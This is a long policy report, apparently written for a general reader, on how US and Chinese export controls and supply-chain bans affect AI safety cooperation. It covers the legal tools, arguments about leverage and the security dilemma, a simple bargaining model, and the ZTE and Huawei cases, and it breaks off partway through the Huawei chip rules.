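# Whether supply-chain and export controls on technology help or hinder AI safety cooperation

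## Export controls, supply-chain bans and AI safety cooperation: the basics

Export controls and supply-chain bans are legal rules that restrict trade in technology for security or foreign policy reasons. Governments use them to keep a rival's equipment out of their networks, to slow a rival's progress, or to have something to concede in a negotiation. In recent years, the United States has aimed its rules mainly at China, starting with telecom equipment, then adding the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) and, in June 2026, AI models themselves. China has its own controls, most importantly on minerals.

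These two countries also dominate advanced AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their joint share of the computing power behind the most capable systems at about 90 per cent. Some risks from these systems cross borders, such as the risk of a model breaking into computer networks with little human help. Reducing those risks requires cooperation between governments that are also restricting each other's trade. People disagree about whether the restrictions hinder that cooperation or make it possible.

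### What leaves a country and what enters it

An export control is a legal rule against sending goods, software or technology to certain foreign destinations or people without a government licence. It can cover ordinary goods. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026), a critical study of one US rule, lists a five-year-old Apple laptop, a Sony PlayStation and a Nokia phone among the goods the rule keeps from certain foreign companies, whoever the seller is.

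A supply-chain exclusion bars a supplier's products from a country's networks or government purchases. On 23 March 2026, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation for import or sale in the United States, and new equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) explained that households could keep their existing routers and shops could keep selling models it had already approved. The FCC can add to the list only when national security agencies direct it to. The list used to name particular companies, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes a recent shift to whole categories of product. The law firm adds that the router ban names no country,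 though it is widely understood to be aimed at China.

A supply-chain exclusion bars a foreign seller from a market but doesn't restrict what the seller builds. Export controls keep inputs from foreign buyers, and under American law they can also restrict a conversation between two scientists in the same laboratory.

### How a US export control works

The legal authority for the US controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress had let the older statute lapse for most of the previous 24 years, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations under the Act.

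A US company that wants to ship a server abroad first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number and a reason for control. The entry for AI chips is based on performance thresholds. The company then checks the destination, because the same item may need a licence for one country but not another. Goods that are not on the list can usually be exported without a licence, but they still fall under the regulations, and BIS can refuse a licence if, for example, the buyer is a weapons programme.

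If the shipment needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which has nine days to grant or deny the application, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Disagreements go through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The committees have 90 days from the application's registration, although some steps don't count towards that limit, and the President has no deadline. A denial must include reasons.

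The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. It restricts exports based more on the buyer than on the item. The best-known organisation on the list is Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, which the department added in 2019.

A listing would have little force if the company could buy equivalent goods from a factory in a third country. The foreign direct product rule prevents much of this by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to Teter, the rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years covered military items and satellites without much controversy. Whether it applied depended on the product, what went into making it and who would receive it. In 2020 the US government removed the product test for certain listed companies. Under the remaining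 tests, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a foreign-made item needs a licence if it comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does, and if the seller knows that a designated company is a party to the deal. The rule covers even unfinished silicon wafers. A chip made in one Asian country and packaged in another can therefore need a US licence before it reaches a Chinese customer, even if it never enters the United States.

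Teter compares this to contamination and argues that a rule broad enough to catch old iPads has lost its link to national security and probably breaches international law. Teter counts more than 150 Huawei affiliates among the designated companies, along with nearly 100 organisations that the US government accuses of supporting China's AI industry. The rule is somewhat narrower than the list of household goods suggests, because it applies only to companies with a special footnote on the Entity List. It also requires a licence, whereas Teter describes a prohibition. The difference is small in practice, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for Huawei and others under the same footnote, and is more lenient only for telecom equipment below the 5G level.

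The last tool, the "deemed export" rule, applies inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people are exempt. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical licence holders. In 2019 the bureau reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications, about 4 per cent of its total, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. The regulations don't cover published research, but a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in the United States may need a licence to read controlled code that an American colleague can open freely. For joint safety research, that may matter more than any rule about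 shipping.

### Who decides, and how fast

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, controls the Entity List. It votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses can appeal to two higher committees, which decide by majority, and finally to the President. These rules affect leverage, the ability to win concessions by threatening to impose restrictions or offering to lift them. A US negotiator can threaten a listing fairly easily, but a removal is harder to promise because a single department can block it in the first vote, and supporters of the removal must then win on appeal.

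The bureau's rules may also be written elsewhere in government. In November 2026 BIS announced a rule on remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or receiving them. Its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff (BIS, 2026).

A general statute on administrative procedure requires public notice and comment for most American regulations and lets people affected by them challenge them in court. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* exempts export controls from nearly all of that statute. The President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the regulations, but the government need not tell the public in advance. For example, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that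 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and that the rule took effect three days later. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS can act even faster by sending a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Anthropic, an American AI developer, received such a letter on 12 June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company switched off its two most advanced models worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

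### Why AI depends on a few suppliers

All these tools are unusually powerful in AI because training and running models requires processing power, known as compute, which comes through a short chain of companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, holds 80 billion transistors, and to print patterns that small, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Much of the finished hardware goes to the data centres of a few cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent it out by the hour. A government with authority over any one of these stages can hold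 up all the later ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large training runs use a lot of power, governments can withhold chips, and calculations can be counted. Ansari also warns that this control depends on the concentration of chipmaking, which is weakening.

### Four kinds of AI safety cooperation

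AI safety cooperation means joint work between countries to reduce severe risks from AI. It takes four forms, which differ a good deal in what they require governments to do.

*Talks and incident lines* are the least demanding form of cooperation. Officials meet to compare their concerns and rules, and they may set up a contact to call when something goes wrong. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and talked again in 2026. Meetings like these take little effort, so they are also easy to cancel.

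*Shared testing and research* needs people, access to models and some trust in each other's methods. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The example also shows the limits of this kind of cooperation, since two allies were testing a rival's product without China's government as a partner.

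*Technical standards* are common definitions, test methods and procedures that engineers from many countries negotiate in international bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. The American and Chinese national standards bodies both belong to the committee that produced it. Export rules can directly affect such work because it depends on who may attend meetings and which documents they may exchange.

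*Verified limits* are agreements not to build or do certain things, with a way for each side to check on the other. For AI, Ansari found only proposals. The closest working model is nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations of their nuclear material. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms that might play a similar role for AI and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, a tamper-proof counter of calculations on the chip would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, and then another four years to spread widely enough. Cloud billing records and electricity meters are available now, but billing records don't cover a company's private data centres, and meter readings alone can't be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

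This report judges each case that follows, from telecom equipment to AI models, by its effect on each of these four. A single overall verdict would hide differences among them, because a rule that ends a joint research project may not affect talks between ministers.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Rivalry between governments affects both technology controls and AI safety cooperation. When relations between two governments sour, they tighten controls and cancel meetings. When relations improve, they tend to do the reverse. Controls and cooperation would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

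A recent American rule shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of export controls on AI talks. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, for a year, as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. About two weeks after that extension, Beijing extended its own suspension of limits on sales of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States until 27 January, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If AI talks went well in those months, the suspended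 controls might not be the reason, because the wider bargain that led to the suspensions could have improved the talks by itself. Talks can also affect controls, as when a government lifts a control to get a meeting or imposes one because a meeting failed.

With two main players and a handful of episodes, there are too few cases for statistics to settle whether controls help or hinder cooperation. Following a single case closely gives better evidence. If a researcher loses access to a colleague's code because a licence was never issued, the rule caused the loss, whatever the state of relations between the countries. Cooperation that stopped where a rule applied but continued where it did not is also useful evidence. The effect on a government's willingness to talk is the hardest to establish. Officials sometimes cite a control as their reason for leaving talks, but they would have reason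 to say so even if they had already decided to leave.

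## The arguments that controls help or hinder cooperation

Much of the dispute about export controls and AI safety is about how governments will respond to pressure. Some analysts expect a government that is falling behind to become more willing to accept limits. Others expect it to build its own supply and to treat talk of safety as another way of holding it back. Both predictions rest on the fact that a few countries control goods that everyone else needs.

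### Where the power of a control comes from

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how that power arises. Networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs. A new bank joins the messaging system that most banks already use, which makes the system more useful to the next bank. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper, faster transfers and weren't thinking about foreign policy.

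A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut opponents out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. They call using either one to coerce other countries weaponized interdependence. Besides authority over the hub, the government needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it. In finance, the United States and its allies had both. On the internet, the United States could collect data from companies on its soil but had no institution for making them cut other countries off. For chips, export-control law lets it order companies to do so, and the foreign direct product rule extends that power to suppliers abroad.

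Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly on a product, not just a large market share, to use it as a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Small Wars Journal (2026), in a summary of Fishman's views, adds that substitutes must be scarce and that cutting off supply must hurt the two sides unequally. Farrell and Newman point out that oil does not qualify because it has too many sellers for any government to stop the flow at one point.

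The same theory predicts that this power wears out. Farrell and Newman expected that the more the United States used its hubs, the harder other states would work to avoid them. The Chinese government had already begun to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after Washington cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018. Farrell and Newman thought losing allies would do damage faster, because allies control hubs of their own or could build them. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell described a United States that had to defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. The theory therefore supports both camps, which disagree about how fast the power wears out.

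### Leverage, and how long it lasts

The fullest case for controls as a route to agreement comes from Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the two presidents met in May 2026. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. The argument runs:

1. China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can catch up.
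2. A government that expects to catch up will not accept limits that would stop it from doing so.
3. Tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months.
4. Facing a wide and growing gap, China would gain from even modest limits on American AI, and it would keep its side of a deal because it would fear detection and retaliation.

McGuire concludes that the United States should apply "maximum pressure" now and seek an agreement later. He sees the alternatives as letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, or waiting for a disaster that frightens both governments into cooperating. Washington and Moscow signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chinese leaders have had no such scare, and according to McGuire, China's military strategists regard arms control as a way for leading powers to protect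 their advantages.

Under McGuire's plan, the United States would keep its chip controls and offer China restraint on American AI. In another version of the leverage argument, the United States would offer chips in return for safety commitments. The two versions need separate treatment because a deal under the second would give up the controls that provide the pressure.

The usual objection to both is that pressure drives the target to self-sufficiency. A government that loses a vital input will pay heavily to make its own, and once it can, withholding that input no longer gives anyone leverage. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, applies political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic leverage. The side imposing the restriction must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy elsewhere,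 and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant. Andrade finds that American trade policy towards China met none of them. Intel, Qualcomm and other US chipmakers earned more in China than at home. When tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, companies moved their sourcing to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. And no Chinese government would grant the implied demand that China accept lasting dependence on American technology.

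Andrade also reports that self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing had been a national goal in China since 2020, and that the Biden administration's controls strengthened China's commitment to it. This weakens the objection a little, because China would have spent a good deal on its own chips anyway. China's success also depends on more than money, and McGuire expects it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

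Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the third step of McGuire's argument. It argues that any single point of control will eventually fail, because smugglers move chips through third countries and developers learn to get more from the hardware they have. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner accept that controls have slowed China's progress but think they only delay when it will have very powerful AI. McGuire answers that the loopholes are a policy choice that Washington could reverse. A delay might be enough for leverage, provided that Washington and Beijing use it to reach an agreement that outlasts the US lead.

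CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that governments now put the credibility of their controls at risk by negotiating over them in trade deals. If Washington eases a security restriction to settle a tariff dispute, Chinese officials have a reason to wait for the next dispute instead of conceding anything on safety.

Leverage may work better on countries that want to join the American supply chain than on a rival trying to leave it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described demand for American chips and data centres in "swing states" such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as a way to win influence there. Buyers have something to lose when a sale comes with conditions, and they have less reason than a rival to see those conditions as an attack.

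### What a lead is for

The idea of using export controls to gain time predates AI. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* takes its title from a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, which describes American controls during the Cold War as aiming for "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. In AI, the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* names Anthropic as the most notable advocate of using export controls and compute restrictions to preserve the American lead. Brundage and Werner say its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI.

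The safety version of this argument is that controls give the leading developer time for safety work. It assumes that testing a powerful model and fixing its faults takes months, that a developer with a close rival cannot spare those months, and that controls keep the rival further behind. If a developer delayed a release by six months, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months, but an 18-month lead would still leave a year. A government with a lead that long could also accept limits without fearing that a rival who cheated would immediately overtake it.

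This argument assumes that the leader will choose to spend the extra time on safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) thinks it will not, because many officials and AI companies believe that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. People who believe this will use a longer lead to go faster. Abiri adds that leads do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

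Abiri criticizes deregulation, and a country could combine strict export controls with strict safety rules at home. But the objection does show that controls alone won't secure more time for safety work. American developers also race one another, and a Chinese company falling further behind gives none of them a reason to wait for the others. Unless a domestic rule or an international agreement makes the leader slow down, it can use the extra months for safety work but doesn't have to. The rival has less time to spare and may cut its own safety work to catch up.

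### Fewer developers at the table

Controls might also help cooperation by keeping the number of advanced developers small, so that fewer parties would have to agree. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter post by someone who works on the controls, argues that severe risks grow as powerful AI spreads and that controls slow the spread. Andrade counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier in the United States and China together. The two governments could summon each chief executive individually to agree on outside audits of large training runs, whereas American trade restrictions had to deal with some 50,000 exporters.

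However, people who agree that there should be few developers may disagree about who they should be, as the newsletter post concedes. The post responds to Zilan Qian, who argues that Americans damage safety work in China and elsewhere when they describe export controls as "AI safety". Qian describes American researchers who assumed that Chinese colleagues would support the controls, or even help with research on them. The post defends the label but concedes that such help is too much to expect. It also expresses doubt that holding back the Chinese models of the time was necessary for safety. As a compromise, it suggests ending chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous uses.

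The number of actors with frontier AI may not stay small either. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Open-weight models can have many users even if few developers make them. And if China builds a separate chip industry, the United States loses a chokepoint and can no longer use its suppliers' sales records to estimate how much compute China has. In Farrell and Newman's terms, heavy use of the chokepoint effect would deprive Washington of the panopticon effect, which the two governments might need to verify limits.

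### How a protective measure looks from the other side

A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to make itself safer unavoidably make another state less safe. John Herz described the idea in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed it in the 1970s. Applied to chips, the argument is that the United States restricts exports to protect itself, Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to keep their country weak, and they respond by moving faster and sharing less. American officials then take that response as proof that they needed the controls.

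Brundage and Werner argue that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies into a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. China could probably also power enormous data centres faster than the United States could. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think the leadership had reached that view. They recommended that Washington keep competing but reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government.

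Supporters of controls sometimes reply that the diplomatic damage is already done, because China has been under strict chip controls since October 2022, and that lifting the controls would give China an advantage without restoring trust. The claim about trust goes too far. Governments do rebuild trust in stages, and the United States and China went from fighting each other in Korea to normal trade relations in 2000. Still, a partial lifting that China expects the next administration to reverse would probably build little trust.

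The political scientist James Fearon observed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that suspicion between two states doesn't by itself explain why they fail to reach an agreement that would leave both better off. Hostile states often make deals, so anyone who says that hostility blocks cooperation must also explain what stops the two sides from agreeing on terms.

### Keeping safety talks apart from chips

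McGuire thinks pressure and dialogue can proceed together, as long as the dialogue covers only safety and excludes export controls. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons without ever helping each other build them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want controls and talks kept apart, but their concern is that safety talks should not be used to limit Chinese capabilities, which they see as the purpose of export controls. McGuire, by contrast, hopes that talks will eventually produce limits on Chinese AI.

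MacCarthy and Schonander argue that China will take part seriously in talks only if it believes they are about safety. American officials say openly that controls exist to slow Chinese AI. If those officials then use a safety meeting to press China to restrict its open-weight models, the Chinese side will see another attempt to slow its AI. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore propose regular exchanges among technical experts on matters such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, with neither side making its safety measures conditional on the other's.

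Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" and rules out trading chips for safety promises. Sheehan argues that a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and that half-hearted testing does not work. This is a strong argument against offering chips in exchange for domestic safety work. It is weaker against offering them for verified limits, where each side cares much more about what the other has stopped doing than about why.

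One government cannot keep chip controls and safety talks separate on its own. By McGuire's account, Chinese diplomats used the 2024 meeting in Geneva to complain about the controls. In official talks, the Chinese delegation faces the same government that wrote them. Separation is easier outside government. According to the newsletter post, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI, which works on safety in China, can talk to Chinese developers because neither had any part in the controls.

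Even a meeting that never mentions chips can transfer capability. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives three examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can just as well teach it to follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can double as training material for cyberattacks.
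- Research into the inner workings of models aims to show that they are safe, but it has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are most valuable to developers who are short of chips.

RAND compares AI safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. During the Cold War, the United States shared electronic lock technology for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union to prevent unauthorised launches. It refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most AI safety techniques themselves eventually, but even a delay of months could matter if progress speeds up.

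RAND favours cooperation on subjects such as risk management, warning thresholds and incident reporting, where China has practical experience. Sheehan would allow some technical exchange, decided case by case. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can calculate such percentages reliably in advance, so cautious officials will tend to follow RAND. The reasoning behind export controls would then limit shared testing and research most, and incident lines and management standards least.

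### Why two sides can miss a bargain that suits both

Fearon's theory helps show which of these obstacles matter for an agreement. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each can fight for it at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Because fighting destroys value, such a split always exists under fairly weak assumptions. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

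States can still fail to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting, for two main reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and then misjudge each other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which at least one state would later have an incentive to break the deal and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon's main example is a shift in power. A rising state cannot credibly promise that it won't demand more once it is strong, so its declining rival may attack early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. Powell (2006) extended this work and traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

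In the usual accounts of the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they can't be sure of each other's motives, so reassurance can help. A commitment problem can arise even when states understand each other perfectly, so a friendlier tone from Washington would not help.

#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two countries race to develop an AI system worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. With probability *d*, the race ends in a disaster that destroys the prize. An agreement would remove the risk of disaster and split the 100 between them. Each side cares only about its average payoff.

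If the weaker side has a chance *p* of winning, racing is worth (1 − *d*) × *p* × 100 to it and (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*) × 100 to the stronger side. The two amounts always add up to (1 − *d*) × 100. An agreement has the full 100 to share, so it leaves a surplus of *d* × 100 whatever *p* is. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the figures are:

| | Weaker side's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the weaker side | Racing is worth, to the stronger side | Weaker side's share in a deal both accept |
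|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 0.5 | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| With controls | 0.2 | 18 | 72 | 18 to 28 |

In this simple setting, controls give the stronger side the leverage to get a much better deal. The range of acceptable splits is 10 points wide in both rows, so controls do not create the deal. Agreement is worthwhile because the race is dangerous.

Now suppose the weaker side expects to get around the controls and return to a chance of 0.5. A fixed split has to satisfy the stronger side today, when its chance of winning a race is 0.8, and the weaker side later, when its chance is 0.5. The stronger side needs (1 − *d*) × 80 and the weaker side needs (1 − *d*) × 50. Only 100 is available, so the split can last only if *d* is at least about 23 per cent. If *d* is 10 per cent, the stronger side needs 72 now and the weaker side will need 45 later, a total of 117. If *d* is 30 per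 cent, they need 56 and 35, a total of 91, so a lasting split exists.

Renegotiating later does not solve this. At a 10 per cent risk, the stronger side could get no more than 55 once the weaker side had recovered, compared with 72 from racing at once. Milder controls would be less of an obstacle to agreement. If they cut the weaker side's chance only to 0.4, a fixed split would need a disaster risk of at least about 9 per cent. In this example, a lasting agreement is hardest to reach when the controls are severe and both sides expect them to fail.

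The same arithmetic applies if the two sides disagree about the present. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and Beijing puts its own at 0.5, their claims again add up to 1.3 times the value of the race. This is close to McGuire's diagnosis that China will not bargain because it believes it can catch up. Tighter controls would help if they changed that belief permanently. If Chinese leaders expected to recover within a few years, the controls would recreate the other form of the problem.

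Trading chips for safety promises is also difficult because the concession shifts power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war. China could likewise keep using chips delivered under an agreement if it later abandoned the agreement.

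The example makes many simplifying assumptions, most importantly that each side can see whether the other has stopped racing. McGuire believes that nobody could currently verify an AI agreement with China. If that is right, either side could take its share and race in secret. The example also holds the risk of disaster constant, although a longer lead might lower it and a more hostile race might raise it. It assumes that both sides know the risk and agree on it, but a government that thought the risk was near zero would see almost nothing to gain from a deal. It includes only two countries, and they lose only the prize in a disaster. Agreement would be more attractive if a disaster also killed large numbers of people.

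### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments could be right, each at a different time or for a different kind of cooperation. But they predict different events, so the cases can be used to test them.

| Argument | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls create leverage | China accepts limits it had refused, soon after controls tighten or in return for relief | Tighter controls bring refusals or counter-controls |
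| A lead buys time for safety | Leading developers test for longer or delay releases as their lead grows | They release models just as fast or faster |
| Fewer actors are easier to coordinate | The number of frontier developers stays small, and they agree on common tests | New developers and chipmakers appear outside the controls |
| Controls and talks can run on separate tracks | Meetings go ahead after new controls and stay on safety | One side cancels, or chips take over the agenda |
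| Controls deepen the security dilemma | Cooperation shrinks even in fields that no control covers, and the target cuts safety work | The target keeps up its safety work and contacts |
| Controls end their own leverage | Spending on substitutes jumps after each restriction, and later threats win less | The target stays dependent despite heavy spending |
| Safety talks look like containment | Chinese officials reject proposals that would limit capabilities but accept exchanges that would not | They treat both kinds of proposal alike |
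| Safety techniques transfer capability | Shared safety methods turn up in stronger Chinese models | Shared methods make models safer with little gain in capability |

If China answers an American control with one of its own and later suspends it in exchange for relief, both governments can claim that leverage worked. But the settlement helps AI safety only if it includes a safety measure that did not exist before the dispute.

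## Huawei and the restrictions on foreign telecom equipment

Years before the United States restricted AI chips, it used most of these tools against two Chinese makers of telecom equipment, ZTE and Huawei. American officials feared that a company under Beijing's authority could spy on the networks it supplied, or disable them in a crisis. Neither dispute was about AI, but they test several of the predictions above, including those about how a target responds to pressure and what persuades allies to join.

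### ZTE: three months without American parts

ZTE built telecom networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Denial Order* (2018), it also admitted deleting and destroying records to hide the trade. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS suspended a denial order, which would have cut the company off from all US exports, on condition that ZTE kept its promises, including one to discipline the staff responsible. ZTE told BIS that it had disciplined them, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018.

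American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. The export ban covered even off-the-shelf parts. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018) that the ban threatened to put ZTE out of business.

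President Trump then announced that he and President Xi were working to rescue the company, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. Under the June settlement, ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow (Crowell & Moring, *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order*, 2018). It also had to replace its whole board and senior leadership. A US compliance team answerable to BIS would monitor the company for ten years (WorldECR, *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE*). BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, and its order (2018) allowed for a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms.

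American leverage over ZTE worked, and the case met all three of Norris's conditions: ZTE needed American parts far more than its suppliers needed ZTE, it could not quickly replace those parts, and it could meet Washington's demands. ZTE also accepted a ten-year monitor, a rare example of a large Chinese company admitting American inspectors. But the inspectors checked one company's export paperwork, and the Chinese government itself conceded nothing.

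The rescue also damaged credibility in the way CSIS warns about, because it turned a penalty for breaking the law into a favour between presidents.

### Keeping the equipment out

Members of Congress from both parties opposed the rescue of ZTE. The Senate voted to restore the ban in June 2018, and Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) reported that Congress was still considering this when Commerce lifted the ban. The final defence act, signed in August, did not restore it, but Section 889 of the act restricted federal purchasing in two stages. From August 2019, federal agencies could not buy telecom equipment from Huawei or ZTE, or certain surveillance equipment from three other Chinese companies. From August 2020, they could not sign contracts with any company that relied on such equipment in its own systems, even for work unrelated to the government, so a software company with one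 federal customer had to check the equipment in its own offices.

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed on 15 May 2019, went beyond government purchasing. It declared a national emergency and allowed the Commerce Secretary to block private purchases of information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", if the purchase posed an undue risk. The order named neither China nor Huawei. Commerce issued its first product ban under the order in June 2024, against antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

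Neither measure removed equipment already in use. Small rural carriers had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and an industry group estimated that as many as a quarter of them used it. In November 2019 the FCC stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei or ZTE. Congress followed in March 2020 with the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which created the Covered List and authorised $1 billion to help carriers remove and replace the equipment.

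A billion dollars was far too little. Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020, but the FCC approved almost $5 billion in costs. Congress did not cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. In the meantime, many carriers kept running equipment that the US government had called a threat to national security.

### How the August 2020 rule cut off chips from Taiwan

Losing its suppliers hurt Huawei much more than losing the American market, where it sold little. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Commerce announced that it would add Huawei to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) records that the bureau added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States in May 2019, another 46 that August, and 38 more in August 2020, 22 of them cloud-computing companies. The bureau cited a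 criminal indictment that accused Huawei of deceiving American investigators, and said Huawei would use the affiliates to evade the controls if they were not listed.

The listing cost Huawei its American parts and Google's apps, but the company could still get its most important chips. It took two more rules to stop them:

1. Huawei designed its own phone and AI processors, largely with American design software. TSMC made them in Taiwan, in plants that contained American machines.
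2. The 2019 listing covered goods from the United States and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. A Taiwanese chip normally fell below that share, so TSMC could keep supplying Huawei.
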